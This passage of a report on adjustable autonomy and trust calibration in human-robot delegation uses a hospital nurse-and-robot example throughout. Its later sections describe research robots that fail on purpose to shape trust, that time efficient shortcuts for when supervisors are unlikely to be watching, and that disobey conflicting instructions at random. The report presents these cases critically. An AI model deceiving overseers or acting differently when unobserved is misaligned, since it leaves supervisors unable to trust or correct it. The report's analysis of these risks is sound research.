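Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2009) extended transfer-of-control strategies to continuous time and to inconsistency between human and machine. Dividing an hour into steps either multiplies the number of states or makes the timing inaccurate, and continuous time avoids this. The loss from coarse steps would be small in the nurse's case. A robot that could act only every 15 minutes would take the decision back at 15 minutes and get 7.34 instead of 7.47. The loss would be larger if the cost jumped at a particular moment, such as when the pharmacy closed.

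Inconsistency arises when the human replies but the machine has evidence against the answer. Suppose the nurse names a drug that the robot's stock record lists as recalled. Following her answer is worth 7 on average, while resolving the disagreement first is worth 10 but takes five minutes. If the disagreement arises t minutes after the first question, resolving it increases the penalty for waiting by 0.02[(t + 5)² − t²] = 0.2t + 0.5. The gain of 3 exceeds this increase only if t is less than 12.5. If the discussion instead has a constant chance of 0.2 a minute of succeeding, and the robot can stop it at any time, it should continue while the expected gain per minute, 0.2 × 3, exceeds the growth in the penalty per minute, 0.04t, which is until minute 15.

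More recent work adds a human who may take over without being asked. In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) model switches of authority as a cooperative game in which human and machine share a goal but the human can override the machine at random. They prove that there are optimal policies that require no deliberate randomness from either player. They also derive formulas for these policies in linear-quadratic systems, where the state changes linearly and penalties depend on squared quantities, such as a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. The formulas don't depend on the vehicle's current position or speed, so a computer can work them out efficiently.

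*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives similar conditions that depend on p, the human's propensity to override. In the simplest case, let g be the expected saving from human control, and let h and a be positive quantities that the model supplies at each step. The machine keeps control while g < h/p. The human is likely to take over when g is between h/p and a/(1 − p), and both agree to a handover when g exceeds a/(1 − p).

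With h = 1 and a = 2, a person with p = 0.5 lets the machine continue up to a saving of 2 and takes over between 2 and 4, while larger savings lead to an agreed handover. With p = 0.8, these thresholds become 1.25 and 10. Someone who overrides readily ends the machine's control at a smaller saving, and usually by taking over rather than by agreement. These conditions treat the propensity to override as given, but a nurse's propensity probably depends on her trust in the robot, which the robot cannot observe directly.

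### Learning which level a robot's competence justifies

Transfer-of-control strategies decide who makes one decision. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, have a robot choose a level of autonomy together with each action in its plan. They use four levels:

- **No autonomy:** a human performs the action.
- **Verified autonomy:** the robot must get approval before it acts.
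- **Supervised autonomy:** the robot acts while a human watches and can override it.
- **Unsupervised autonomy:** the robot acts with no human involved.

The planner combines three models. The first describes the environment, including the cost of each action. The second contains an autonomy profile, which lists the levels of autonomy the robot may use for each action in each state. The third predicts the human's response and its cost to her. At the verified level she approves or refuses the action, and at the supervised level she overrides the robot or does nothing. The probabilities of these responses are unknown at first, and the robot learns them from her feedback. It chooses actions and levels to minimise the total expected cost of reaching its goal, using only the levels the autonomy profile allows.

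Suppose a hospital robot reaches a closed door. It can call a nurse to open the door, which places a burden of 6 units on her, or ask her for permission to open it itself, which places a burden of 2. If she refuses permission, she has to open the door as well. With a 90% chance of approval, the average burden of asking is 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.6, so the robot should ask. With a 20% chance, it is 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, so the robot should call her to open the door straight away. Asking is better when the chance of approval exceeds one in three.

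Basich and colleagues define a robot's competence for an action as the autonomy level with the lowest expected cost, given perfect knowledge of how the human responds. Competence therefore depends on both the human and the robot. A robot that can open every door safely has low competence in this sense if its nurse refuses four out of five requests, and a poor robot can have high measured competence if its nurse approves everything without looking. A system is level-optimal if its plan uses the competence level in every state, and ε-level-optimal if it does so in all but a fraction ε of states. According to *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), a more level-optimal system has learned to make better use of both the human's capabilities and its own.

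To find its competence level, a robot may have to try levels that its autonomy profile currently forbids. Basich and colleagues propose gated exploration, in which the robot must get a human's permission before it tries a new level. They prove that the system converges to level-optimality, whatever it first assumes about the human's responses, under these conditions:

1. The human answers identical questions consistently, apart from occasional errors.
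2. Her responses come from a fixed probability distribution, and the robot's estimates of it converge.
3. The robot keeps encountering every combination of state and action.
4. A path of neighbouring levels leads from the robot's initial level to its competence level, and the human is willing to allow every level on the path.

The fourth condition can fail in a hospital if, for example, a nurse would let a robot open doors unsupervised but will never watch it do so. A robot that starts at the verified level then cannot reach the unsupervised level, because supervised autonomy lies between them.

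The second condition is also demanding, since a nurse who sees the robot improve will probably approve more of its requests. Basich and colleagues reply that her responses should settle as she gets to know the robot, provided its abilities stay fixed. The problem is harder if she responds to something the robot can't perceive. In their example, a robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and it can't tell the two kinds apart. The human's correct approvals then look random to the robot. It still converges, but possibly to a low level of competence at which it asks about doors it could have opened.

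### What the simulated robots learned

Basich and colleagues tested the approach in simulation, running each experiment ten times. A campus delivery robot had to cross roads and pass through coloured doors, whose colours meant different things in different buildings. At these obstacles it initially had to ask for approval or call a human. When it repeated one delivery, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150 it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a human. By then, after around 275 human responses, it was almost completely level-optimal in the states it could still reach and about 90% level-optimal across the whole campus.

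When the deliveries varied, the robot took about 450 episodes and 375 responses to become nearly level-optimal across the campus. It learned more slowly because it visited each place less often, but it would have been better prepared for a new delivery.

The third experiment involved an autonomous car that had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Before entering the lane, the car could ask for permission. Within a few seconds it was in the lane and could no longer safely wait for a reply, so the autonomy profile replaced approval with supervision and a possible override. The car reached almost 90% level-optimality with fewer than 60 responses.

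These percentages measure how well the software learned the responses of a simulated human. They do not show that a real supervisor would respond as consistently or give correct approvals. The car also stopped learning once it passed obstacles without supervision, because the human no longer gave feedback. If its brakes later deteriorated, it would have no new feedback from which to learn that it should return to a lower level of autonomy.

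### A manager that learns whom to put in charge

The human in a competence-aware system always has the final authority. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation Between Error-Prone AI and Human Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) instead uses a separate software manager to decide at every step whether the human or the AI should act next.

They tested it on grids of 10 by 15 cells, in which a team of two navigators had to get from a start to a goal. One navigator represented the AI and used a standard reinforcement-learning method. The other represented the human and chose moves by recalling the results of similar past situations, giving more weight to recent and frequent memories. No people took part. In some cells one navigator was liable to make a wrong move, and in others both were.

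The manager was not given these error rates and did not see the navigators' individual moves. It learned only from the result of each complete game, which was 100 minus the number of steps if the team reached the goal and −100 minus the number of steps otherwise. In cells where only one navigator could err, it learned to prefer the other. Where both could err, with probabilities of 25% and 75%, it almost always chose the more reliable one. The managed team performed up to 80% better than an error-prone navigator working alone, and the trained manager outperformed one that chose at random by up to 38%.

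The manager's preferences were weaker when both navigators had an error rate of 25%. Even the wrong navigator made no error three times out of four, so the result of a whole game gave the manager little information about each choice. This helps explain why it trained on 20,000 games. A hospital robot that made ten deliveries a day would take more than five years to gain as much experience, so a real manager would need a good simulation or more direct feedback. The experiment also made every handover instant and without penalty, whereas switching between a nurse and a robot at every corridor would quickly exhaust the nurse.

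### What the models assume and which requirements they meet

All these models need a common measure of success, and most need a lot of other information as well. Scerri and colleagues assume that the designer knows how good each party's decisions are, how reply times are distributed and how much harm waiting does. They also assume that a user who replies gives the right answer. Basich and colleagues let the robot learn the human's responses but give it the cost function and a model of the environment. Fuchs and colleagues assume the least in advance, but their model needs the most experience.

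Asking can be harmful if the robot uses the wrong reply rate. Suppose it still uses a rate of 0.1 a minute for the nurse, but she is handling an emergency and her true rate is 0.02. If the robot waits ten minutes, its expected utility is 4.97, less than the 6 it would get by deciding at once. With the correct rate, it would wait two minutes and get 6.08. The nurse's current availability can therefore matter more than the exact quality of her decisions.

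The following table compares the three approaches with the five requirements for a theory of adjustable autonomy.

| Requirement | Transfer-of-control strategies | Competence-aware systems | Learned manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct levels of delegation | Partly: who decides, and for how long | Yes: four levels of human involvement | No: only who makes the next move |
| Link from level to autonomy | Yes, for the single decision | Yes, for each action | Yes, for the next move |
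| Trust selects the level | Through the expected quality of decisions | Through expected costs and the human's responses | Through past team results |
| Level changes as results come in | Yes, as time passes and circumstances change | Yes, as the state changes and feedback arrives | Yes, after training |
| Separate levels for aspects of a task | No: each decision is treated alone | Yes, for each state and action | Only where the aspects are separate moves |

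The models are strongest on changing the level of autonomy during a task, a problem Falcone and Castelfranchi left open in 1999. They are much weaker on which choices the delegator leaves to the agent. None of them distinguishes a robot that must follow a given plan from one that may choose any plan for a given goal. They also reduce trust to a probability or a cost, so a designer can't use them to tell whether a bad result came from poor ability, a lack of commitment or a broken lift.

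Treating each decision separately is a serious limitation on a busy ward. If five robots each calculate that the nurse will probably answer within ten minutes and all ask her at once, she will take longer to answer each one. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using such decision rules to determine when today's AI agents should act, request information, seek authorisation or return control. The models would then have to account for uncertain results from software tools, permissions, people's availability and whether an action can be undone. The paper adds that even if an agent can earn more autonomy, it should still respect the limits its user has chosen.

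In the nurse's case, acting first could be better if the robot's choice is reversible. Suppose the robot fetches its own choice of substitute at once, the patient is due to take it 15 minutes later, and the nurse can exchange it until then with no loss of utility. She has a 78% chance of replying in time, so the expected utility is 6 + 0.78 × 4 = 9.1, compared with 7.47 for waiting ten minutes before acting. Acting first remains better as long as each exchange reduces utility by less than about 2.1. The nurse cannot correct the choice once the patient has swallowed the drug, so the robot still needs authority to choose the drug before anyone administers it.

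## Measuring and updating trust during the work

So far, this report has treated the nurse's trust in the robot as a fixed number. If she trusts its choice of route at 0.7 on Monday and it makes ten deliveries by Friday, that number should change. She needs a current estimate of the robot's reliability to choose a level of delegation. The robot can use an estimate of her trust to predict whether she will intervene. That estimate can be accurate even when her trust is far above or below the robot's reliability.

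### A time-series model

An early model comes from Lee and Moray (1992), who studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*. The operators could leave the plant to automatic controllers or run it by hand, and faults sometimes occurred. As Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, summarise the approach, it predicts present trust from trust at the previous moment, task performance and the occurrence of failures. A simplified version is

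T(t) = φ · T(t − 1) + a · P(t) − b · F(t),

where P is performance and F is 1 if a failure occurs and 0 otherwise. The researcher fits φ, a and b to the operators' own ratings of their trust.

Suppose φ is 0.8, a is 0.16 and b is 0.2, and P stays at 1. Without failures, the nurse's trust settles at 0.8. One failure lowers it to 0.6, and three good deliveries raise it only to about 0.7, so half of the loss remains. Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found this kind of delay, with the effects of faults on trust spread over several trials.

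In a further experiment for the thesis, a time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for at least 60% of the variation in how operators divided the work between themselves and the automation. Self-confidence here means confidence in controlling the plant by hand. A nurse who trusts the robot at 0.8 may still walk to the pharmacy because she is more confident in herself, so her choice is an imperfect measure of her trust.

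### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang instead describe trust with a Beta distribution, which represents uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. It has two positive parameters, α and β, and its mean is α / (α + β). Each success adds a weight wₛ to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β.

Suppose the nurse starts with α = 1 and β = 1, which treats every level of reliability as equally likely. The robot then completes eight deliveries and fails two. If both weights are 1, α becomes 1 + 8 = 9 and β becomes 1 + 2 = 3. Her trust is 9 / 12 = 0.75, slightly below the 0.8 she requires. If each failure counts three times as much as a success, β becomes 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 and her trust is 9 / 16 = 0.56.

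| | Failures weigh 1 | Failures weigh 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after eight successes and two failures | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| After one more success | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| After one more failure instead | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Long-run trust if the robot succeeds 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Guo and Yang give failures more weight than successes because earlier studies found that bad experiences with automation usually affect trust more than good ones. Equal weights can reproduce this only when trust is above one half. For a nurse with α = 4 and β = 8, whose trust is 0.33, a success raises trust by 0.05 and a failure lowers it by 0.03 under equal weights of 1. With a failure weight of 3, the failure lowers it by 0.07.

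Giving failures extra weight helps to predict how people's trust changes, but it distorts an estimate of reliability. In the long run, trust in a robot that succeeds with probability r approaches r · wₛ / (r · wₛ + (1 − r) · w_f). With a failure weight of 3, the robot would have to succeed more than 92% of the time before the nurse's trust passed 0.8. She set that threshold high because failures have serious consequences, so weighting failures more heavily in the estimate would count those consequences twice. She should normally use equal weights when choosing a level of delegation.

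Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task with four drones. The drones' alerts were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the participants rated their trust after each trial. The model's typical prediction error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, significantly lower than that of earlier models. The model used some of each person's ratings to predict the rest, so its errors would probably be larger for a robot that never asks the nurse about her trust. Guo and Yang also found three types of participants, which they called Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers.

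The Beta model assumes that the robot's reliability is constant, so it gives a failure last year the same weight as one this morning. Suppose the robot has succeeded in 90 of 100 deliveries when its label scanner breaks. With equal weights, it would have to fail twelve times in a row before the nurse's trust fell below 0.8. If she had multiplied α and β by 0.9 before each update, so that old results gradually lost their influence, about two failures would be enough. But with faster forgetting, a couple of unlucky deliveries can also make a good robot lose its autonomy.

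### Inferring trust from behaviour

A robot can't ask its supervisor for a trust rating every minute. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), which infers trust mostly from events during the work. It was built for a supervisor who occasionally takes over from a robot, such as a drone following a coastline.

OPTIMo divides the work into short time windows. For each window k, it takes the following inputs:

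- the robot's task performance, pₖ;
- whether the supervisor intervened;
- whether something unrelated to trust, such as a change of target, could explain an intervention;
- any button presses by which the supervisor reports that her trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same;
- an occasional direct rating of trust.

The model first predicts how performance will have changed trust. The predicted values spread around

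mₖ = tₖ₋₁ + ω₀ + ω₁ · pₖ + ω₂ · (pₖ − pₖ₋₁),

where tₖ₋₁ is trust in the previous window and the weights ω differ between supervisors. It then applies Bayes' rule: it multiplies the probability of each possible value of trust by the probability that a supervisor with that much trust would have acted as this one did, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The output is a probability distribution over the supervisor's current trust, which also shows how uncertain the estimate is.

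Suppose the nurse's trust is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8. She takes over the robot in a given window with probability 0.5 at the lower value and 0.1 at the higher one. If she takes over, the probability of the lower value rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, and her expected trust falls from 0.55 to 0.38. If she took over only because the patient had moved to another ward, the estimate should hardly change.

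OPTIMo calculates its performance input from how often the robot's software fails to produce a command, so a robot that keeps producing commands while steering down the wrong corridor appears to be performing well. The supervisor's interventions can partly correct this. In Xu's user study, trust ratings were much more strongly related to the frequency of interventions than to the robot's record of failures.

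Xu reports that OPTIMo predicted supervisors' ratings more accurately, and at shorter intervals, than several earlier models. Guo and Yang later reported that their Beta model had significantly lower error than OPTIMo on the drone data. That comparison covers one surveillance task, so it doesn't show which model would work better for a robot whose supervisor often takes over.

Ratings and behaviour can also diverge. When Xu's participants repeated the same scenarios, they intervened about as often as before, but their trust ratings changed significantly. Some said they had pressed the "trust gained" or "trust lost" button by accident, and OPTIMo includes an error term for this. A robot predicting interventions should therefore give more weight to past interventions than to ratings, while a designer who wants to know whether users feel comfortable with the robot should ask them.

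Physiological signals are a third source of evidence when a person neither speaks nor intervenes. Guo and Yang describe one project that used brain activity and skin conductance to classify people as trusting or distrusting, and another that used eye movements, such as how long a person looks at one point. They object that the sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise. The signals would also be hard to interpret in a hospital, where a nurse's skin conductance may rise because her patient is getting worse. If researchers train the classifier on people's ratings of their own trust, errors in those ratings also carry over to its results.

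### Planning with a hidden level of trust

A robot that can estimate a person's trust can also consider how its next action will change that trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) models this decision as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The state combines the visible world with the person's trust, which the robot cannot see. The robot maintains a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7 and updates these probabilities based on its own results and the person's interventions. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, taking into account how changes in trust will affect later rewards.

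In the experiment, a robot had to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As it reached for each object, the participant could let it continue or pick up the object themselves.

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues used data from 222 online participants to learn how trust changes and how it affects interventions. In their model, a person who thinks the robot will succeed with probability b lets it continue with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v is the expected reward of doing so. For the glass, v is 3b − 9(1 − b). If successes with a few bottles raise b from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance that the person lets the robot take the glass rises from 14% to 86%. For a bottle, the same change raises the chance only from 65% to 71%. The robot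 should therefore start with the bottles, where distrust has little effect on whether the person intervenes.

The evidence that trust improves these predictions is weak. The model with trust fitted the data slightly better than one without it (log-likelihood −153.37 against −156.40), but it has at least three more parameters, and a standard penalty of one unit per parameter would cancel almost all of the gain.

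Teams nevertheless earned significantly more reward with the trust-aware plan than with a short-sighted plan that ignored trust and started with the glass. Chen and colleagues found this both in a study with 201 online participants and in one with 20 people and a real robot. Under the trust-aware plan, online participants intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass, while those with the real robot never intervened on the can and intervened 71% less often on the glass. Average trust did not differ significantly between the plans, so the main benefit seems to have come from attempting the glass when trust was already high.

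The robot never failed in these experiments, so more trust was always justified. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that dropped the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should intervene. They also allowed the robot to fail on purpose and reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3.

The plan that maximised reward started with the can, to test the person's trust. If the person let the robot continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, which made the person more likely to intervene on the glass. The plan that maximised trust attempted the glass first, when the person was most likely to intervene and so least likely to see the robot drop it. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the average reward was −1.65 when maximising trust and −1.36 when maximising reward. The difference is small but statistically significant, and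 shows that the two aims can conflict.

Deliberate failure is a poor way to correct over-trust, because it gives the person a false belief about how well the robot handles bottles in order to prevent a mistake with the glass. Chen and colleagues used it partly because their robot arm had no means of verbal communication. A hospital robot could send a message saying that it often drops glass. Their model also represents trust as a single number for the whole robot, so trust in one skill can't fall while trust in another stays the same. They suggest a model with several dimensions of trust might be more accurate.

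### Asking for help and changing autonomy

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, gave a simulated robot the option of asking for help when trust was low. The robot collected objects from grocery shelves while a person watched. A successful attempt earned 3 points and a failed one lost 4. If the robot asked for help, the person steered its arm and the team earned 1 point. If the person interrupted without a request, the team earned nothing.

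Mangalindan and colleagues used the behaviour of 33 participants, who decided whether to let a robot continue, to estimate a model in which trust is either high or low. The robot succeeded in 97% of attempts when nothing obstructed its arm and in 75% when there were obstacles. With obstacles, participants let the robot continue 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. Without obstacles, they almost always let it continue.

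An easy task therefore reveals little about trust. The model starts with an 82% probability that trust is high. By Bayes' rule, one interruption in a difficult trial lowers this to about 32%, because interruptions are more than nine times as likely when trust is low. Letting the robot continue in an easy trial barely changes the initial 82%.

The best plan was never to ask for help in easy trials, and to ask in difficult ones unless the probability of high trust exceeded about 0.73. This threshold follows almost entirely from the reward in the current trial, not from effects on future trust. If the person doesn't interrupt, a difficult attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average. Allowing for interruptions, it is worth 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.18 when trust is high and 0.43 × 1.25 = 0.54 when it is low. The average over the two trust levels is 1, the value of asking for help, when the probability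 of high trust is about 0.73.

In a second experiment, with usable data from 18 participants, this plan earned a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked for help. Participants also gave the trust-aware robot higher trust ratings. However, for a robot that ignores trust, the estimated value of a difficult attempt was 1.02, almost the same as the 1 point for asking. A robot that always asked for help in difficult trials would have been a better comparison, because it would show how much of the gain came from estimating trust and how much came simply from asking.

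Asking for help may also repair trust. In the model, low trust has a 13% chance of becoming high after a request in a difficult trial, but the reported uncertainty is 17 percentage points, so the effect may not exist. Mangalindan and colleagues checked the hidden state against participants' ratings and found that the median probability of high trust increased with the rating. This supports calling the state "trust", but the probabilities varied a lot for middling ratings, and nobody gave a rating below 3 out of 10.

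A remote robot may also have to infer trust from messages alone. In *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, Li and Zhang (2023) infer it from the timing of commands. In their relational event model, the rate of each type of message depends on trust and on earlier messages. They use Bayes' rule to update the estimate of trust as messages arrive or fail to arrive.

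For example, suppose the nurse asks the robot for a status update six times an hour on average when her trust is low and twice an hour when it is high. The probability of ten minutes of silence is then 37% if her trust is low and 72% if it is high. If the two levels were equally likely beforehand, ten minutes of silence raises the probability of high trust from 50% to 66%. But if she was silent because of an emergency, her silence is not evidence of trust, and the robot may widen its autonomy just when she is least able to supervise it.

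Li and Zhang define the robot's autonomy as the probability that it disobeys an instruction that conflicts with its own reasoning. In stable periods, the robot matches this autonomy to the estimated level of trust. When trust is low or has just fallen, it also tries to repair trust, for example by explaining its decision. This definition is unusual because it concerns the power to overrule the human. It also creates a practical problem, since a nurse, for example, would find it hard to plan around a robot that disobeys at random.

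Sixteen students tested the system in a simulated search-and-rescue game in which a gas leak could cause an explosion. With the adaptive robots, they completed the task without an explosion almost every time and sent significantly fewer commands than with robots whose autonomy was fixed. All 16 preferred the adaptive robots, although two wanted a manual override. The study can't show that estimating trust caused the improvement, because only the adaptive robots used trust repair.

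### Building trust and calibrating it

Unlike building trust, calibrating it to the robot's reliability may mean lowering it. Suppose the robot chooses a good route 70% of the time. If a friendly manner raises the nurse's trust from 0.7 to 0.9, she will delegate the choice and expect a payoff of 7, but the real expected payoff is still 1, compared with 4 for choosing the route herself. An agreeable manner raised affective trust in the 2025 tower-building study. If the robot instead shows the nurse that its map is current, her trust should rise to 0.95, as in the earlier example, and delegating becomes worthwhile.

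True evidence can also mislead if it comes from the wrong task. A week of successfully carrying gloves is little evidence that a robot can choose a substitute drug. The two experiments on trust-aware planning gave different results on how far trust transfers between tasks. Moving bottles increased trust in Chen and colleagues' robot, and participants then intervened less when it went to move the glass. In Mangalindan and colleagues' model, success in an easy trial never restored low trust, while success in a difficult one did so 64% of the time. One possible reason is that trust is easier to build at first than to repair after a failure. The nurse can avoid relying on transfer by keeping a separate Beta distribution for each aspect of the delivery.

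*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023; first released in 2021) gives a particularly clear example of the incentive to build trust. The robot often has a more efficient plan than the one its supervisor expects, perhaps because it knows a shortcut. If the supervisor sees it following that plan, she may lose trust and stop it. The robot therefore follows the expected plan while trust is low and switches to the more efficient one once trust is high, when the supervisor is less likely to be watching. From a user study, Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated that people monitored the robot 72%, 64%, 52% and 23% of the time at four increasing levels of trust.

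Zahedi and Sreedharan recruited 79 participants to supervise ten rounds of robot tasks. Average total cost, which included the robot's plans and the time people spent monitoring, was 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with one that always followed the expected plan. Much of this gap could come from a single task, in which the expected plan had a cost of 500 and the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 19. Final trust was 0.74 out of 1 with the trust-aware robot and 0.39 with a robot that always took the lowest-cost plan. The researchers excluded participants who monitored three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of the robot. This is reasonable for comparing the plans, but it also removes the people most at risk of over-trust.

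In their model, an unexpected plan always raises trust if nobody watches it and trust is not already at its maximum, because the supervisor sees only that the robot has achieved its goal. For example, if the hospital robot takes an unwatched shortcut past the boiler room and the heat spoils the drug, the nurse's trust still goes up because the box arrives at 13:55.

Zahedi and Sreedharan reply that they assume the robot has a correct model of the task, so complete trust does no harm. If the model might be wrong, they propose adding a small probability that the robot fails when nobody is watching, with a large penalty for such failures. Depending on these values, the robot would then build less than complete trust. Chen and colleagues' defence is instead that their robot maximises the team's reward and uses trust only as a means to that end. In the simulation, it therefore lowers the person's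 trust when that trust is too high.

Both replies depend on how accurate the robot's probabilities are and how well its reward is specified. A robot that wrongly assigns a probability of 0.1% to heat damage will still encourage the nurse to stop watching. A robot rewarded only for punctual deliveries has no reason to correct her belief that it also checks the temperature. A robot that plans for reward may also deceive people whenever doing so increases its reward, as the deliberate failures with the bottles show.

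A hospital could reduce the risk by restricting how the robot may influence trust. It could let the robot report its success rate for the task, admit uncertainty and ask for help, but forbid it from failing deliberately or timing its shortcuts for when nobody is watching. The hospital should also compare the nurse's trust with the robot's results. If her trust was around 0.9 over 100 deliveries and only 70 succeeded, she trusts the robot too much, even if she feels comfortable with it.

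Such a comparison needs results that don't depend on the nurse's decision to look. If the robot makes ten deliveries a day, the hospital could fully inspect one chosen at random, even when everybody trusts the robot. If the robot's reliability fell from 95% to 70%, these inspections would take a little over three days on average to reveal a failure.

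## Delegation when the machine's aims may differ from the delegator's

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 model, the delegatee is assumed to be trying to help and to have no goals of its own. A hospital could easily acquire a robot that doesn't fit this assumption. For example, a supplier that charges for every box of gloves might own the robot that restocks them and program it to maximise revenue. The robot may predict the ward's needs perfectly and still bring too many gloves. The same could happen without a commercial motive if the developers trained the robot to avoid empty shelves and forgot to penalise waste.

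### The principal-agent problem

Economists call delegation a principal-agent problem when the delegatee (the agent) has different aims from the delegator (the principal) and knows or does something the principal cannot observe.

The delegator may be unable to observe the agent's action. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) studied agents whose private actions affect the chances of different outcomes, and derived a condition under which adding imperfect information improves a contract based on the payoff alone. Burnett and colleagues' simulation addressed a problem of this kind with contracts that paid delegatees for effort or results.

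In the glove example, the nurse can see how many boxes arrive but not how many the ward will need, and she can't pay the robot to be more honest. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, analyse a principal who cannot commit to payments that depend on what happens. The principal instead commits to a set of permitted decisions, and the agent chooses the one it prefers. Bengt Holmström asked in 1977 how large that set should be, and *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) restates the question as how much discretion to grant a decision-maker who is better informed but potentially biased.

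### The best limit on a biased delegatee

Suppose the ward will need between 0 and 100 boxes tomorrow, with every quantity equally likely. Let θ be that need, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Only the robot can observe θ. If it brings a quantity a, measured on the same scale, the nurse's loss is (a − θ)², so a large error is much worse than a small one. The robot's software gives its highest score to a delivery of θ + b. With b = 0.2, the robot always aims to bring 20 boxes too many.

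The nurse sets a cap c and lets the robot bring anything up to it. The cap binds on days when θ is above c − b. The robot then brings c whatever the exact need, and with squared losses the best single quantity for those days is their average need:

c = [(c − b) + 1] / 2,

which gives c = 1 − b.

Moving the cap slightly also changes which days it affects, but this makes no difference at the margin, because on the borderline day the robot brings c whether or not the cap applies. For b = 0.2, the cap is 80 boxes, and it limits the robot when the ward needs more than 60. The expected loss is b² − 4b³/3 for any b up to 0.5.

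| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

If the robot has no discretion, the nurse orders 50 boxes every day. At b = 0.5, the robot prefers at least 50 boxes on any day but is allowed to bring at most 50. It therefore always brings 50, as it would with no discretion, and the nurse gains nothing from its perfect information.

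Even the best cap is sometimes too low. On a day when the ward needs 100 boxes, the nurse and the robot would both do better with more than the 80 the cap allows. But if she raised the cap to 100, the robot would bring 90 boxes on a day when the ward needed 70.

Whether a cap is the best limit depends on how needs are distributed. With uniform needs, no other set of permitted quantities does better. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with different needs where another set beats a cap. Suppose b = 0.1 and the ward needs either 40 or 90 boxes, with equal chances. The nurse should permit exactly those two quantities. Without a limit, the robot would bring 50 or 100, but the nearest permitted quantity is what the ward needs in both cases, so the loss is zero. The best cap, 90, lets the robot bring 50 when the ward needs 40, for an expected loss of 0.005.

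A new ward may have no record of its needs. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule that minimizes the worst-case loss. If the nurse must choose one fixed set of permitted quantities, she should allow anything from 0 to 100 boxes when b is at most 0.5, and only 50 boxes when b is larger. The case for a cap of 1 − b therefore depends on knowing how likely each level of need is.

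She can improve on this guarantee by drawing the permitted set at random. The optimal rule always permits a default quantity, never permits quantities just above it, and sometimes permits an interval of larger quantities with random limits. At b = 0.5, the default is about 41 boxes and the interval never starts below about 59, so a robot that would prefer slightly more than the default has to take either the default or much more. The worst-case loss at this b falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. At b = 0.2, it falls only from 0.040 to 0.039, which would hardly justify having to explain a lottery to the staff.

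### Formal and real authority

Instead of capping the robot's choice in advance, the nurse could keep the final decision and listen to the robot's advice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Formal authority corresponds to decision authority. A superior with formal authority who knows little about the options will rationally approve whatever her subordinate proposes, provided their aims are not too far apart.

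Suppose the ward has to choose a wound dressing. The best one for patients is worth 10. The robot favours the one its supplier earns more from, which is worth 8 on average. The robot has a 90% chance of finding out what the options are worth, and the nurse has a 30% chance. If neither knows, the ward keeps its present dressing, worth 0.

- If the nurse keeps formal authority, she chooses the best dressing when she is informed and otherwise accepts the robot's proposal. The expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 8 = 8.04.
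- If she gives the robot formal authority, it chooses its favourite when it is informed and otherwise takes her suggestion. The expected value is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 = 7.5.

Even in the first arrangement, the robot has real authority 63% of the time. If a heavier workload cut the nurse's chance of being informed to 10%, the robot's share would rise to 81% without any change in the rules. Some approvals that users give AI agents without much thought may be reasonable for the same reason, but they become harmful when the agent's aims are further from the user's than the user believes.

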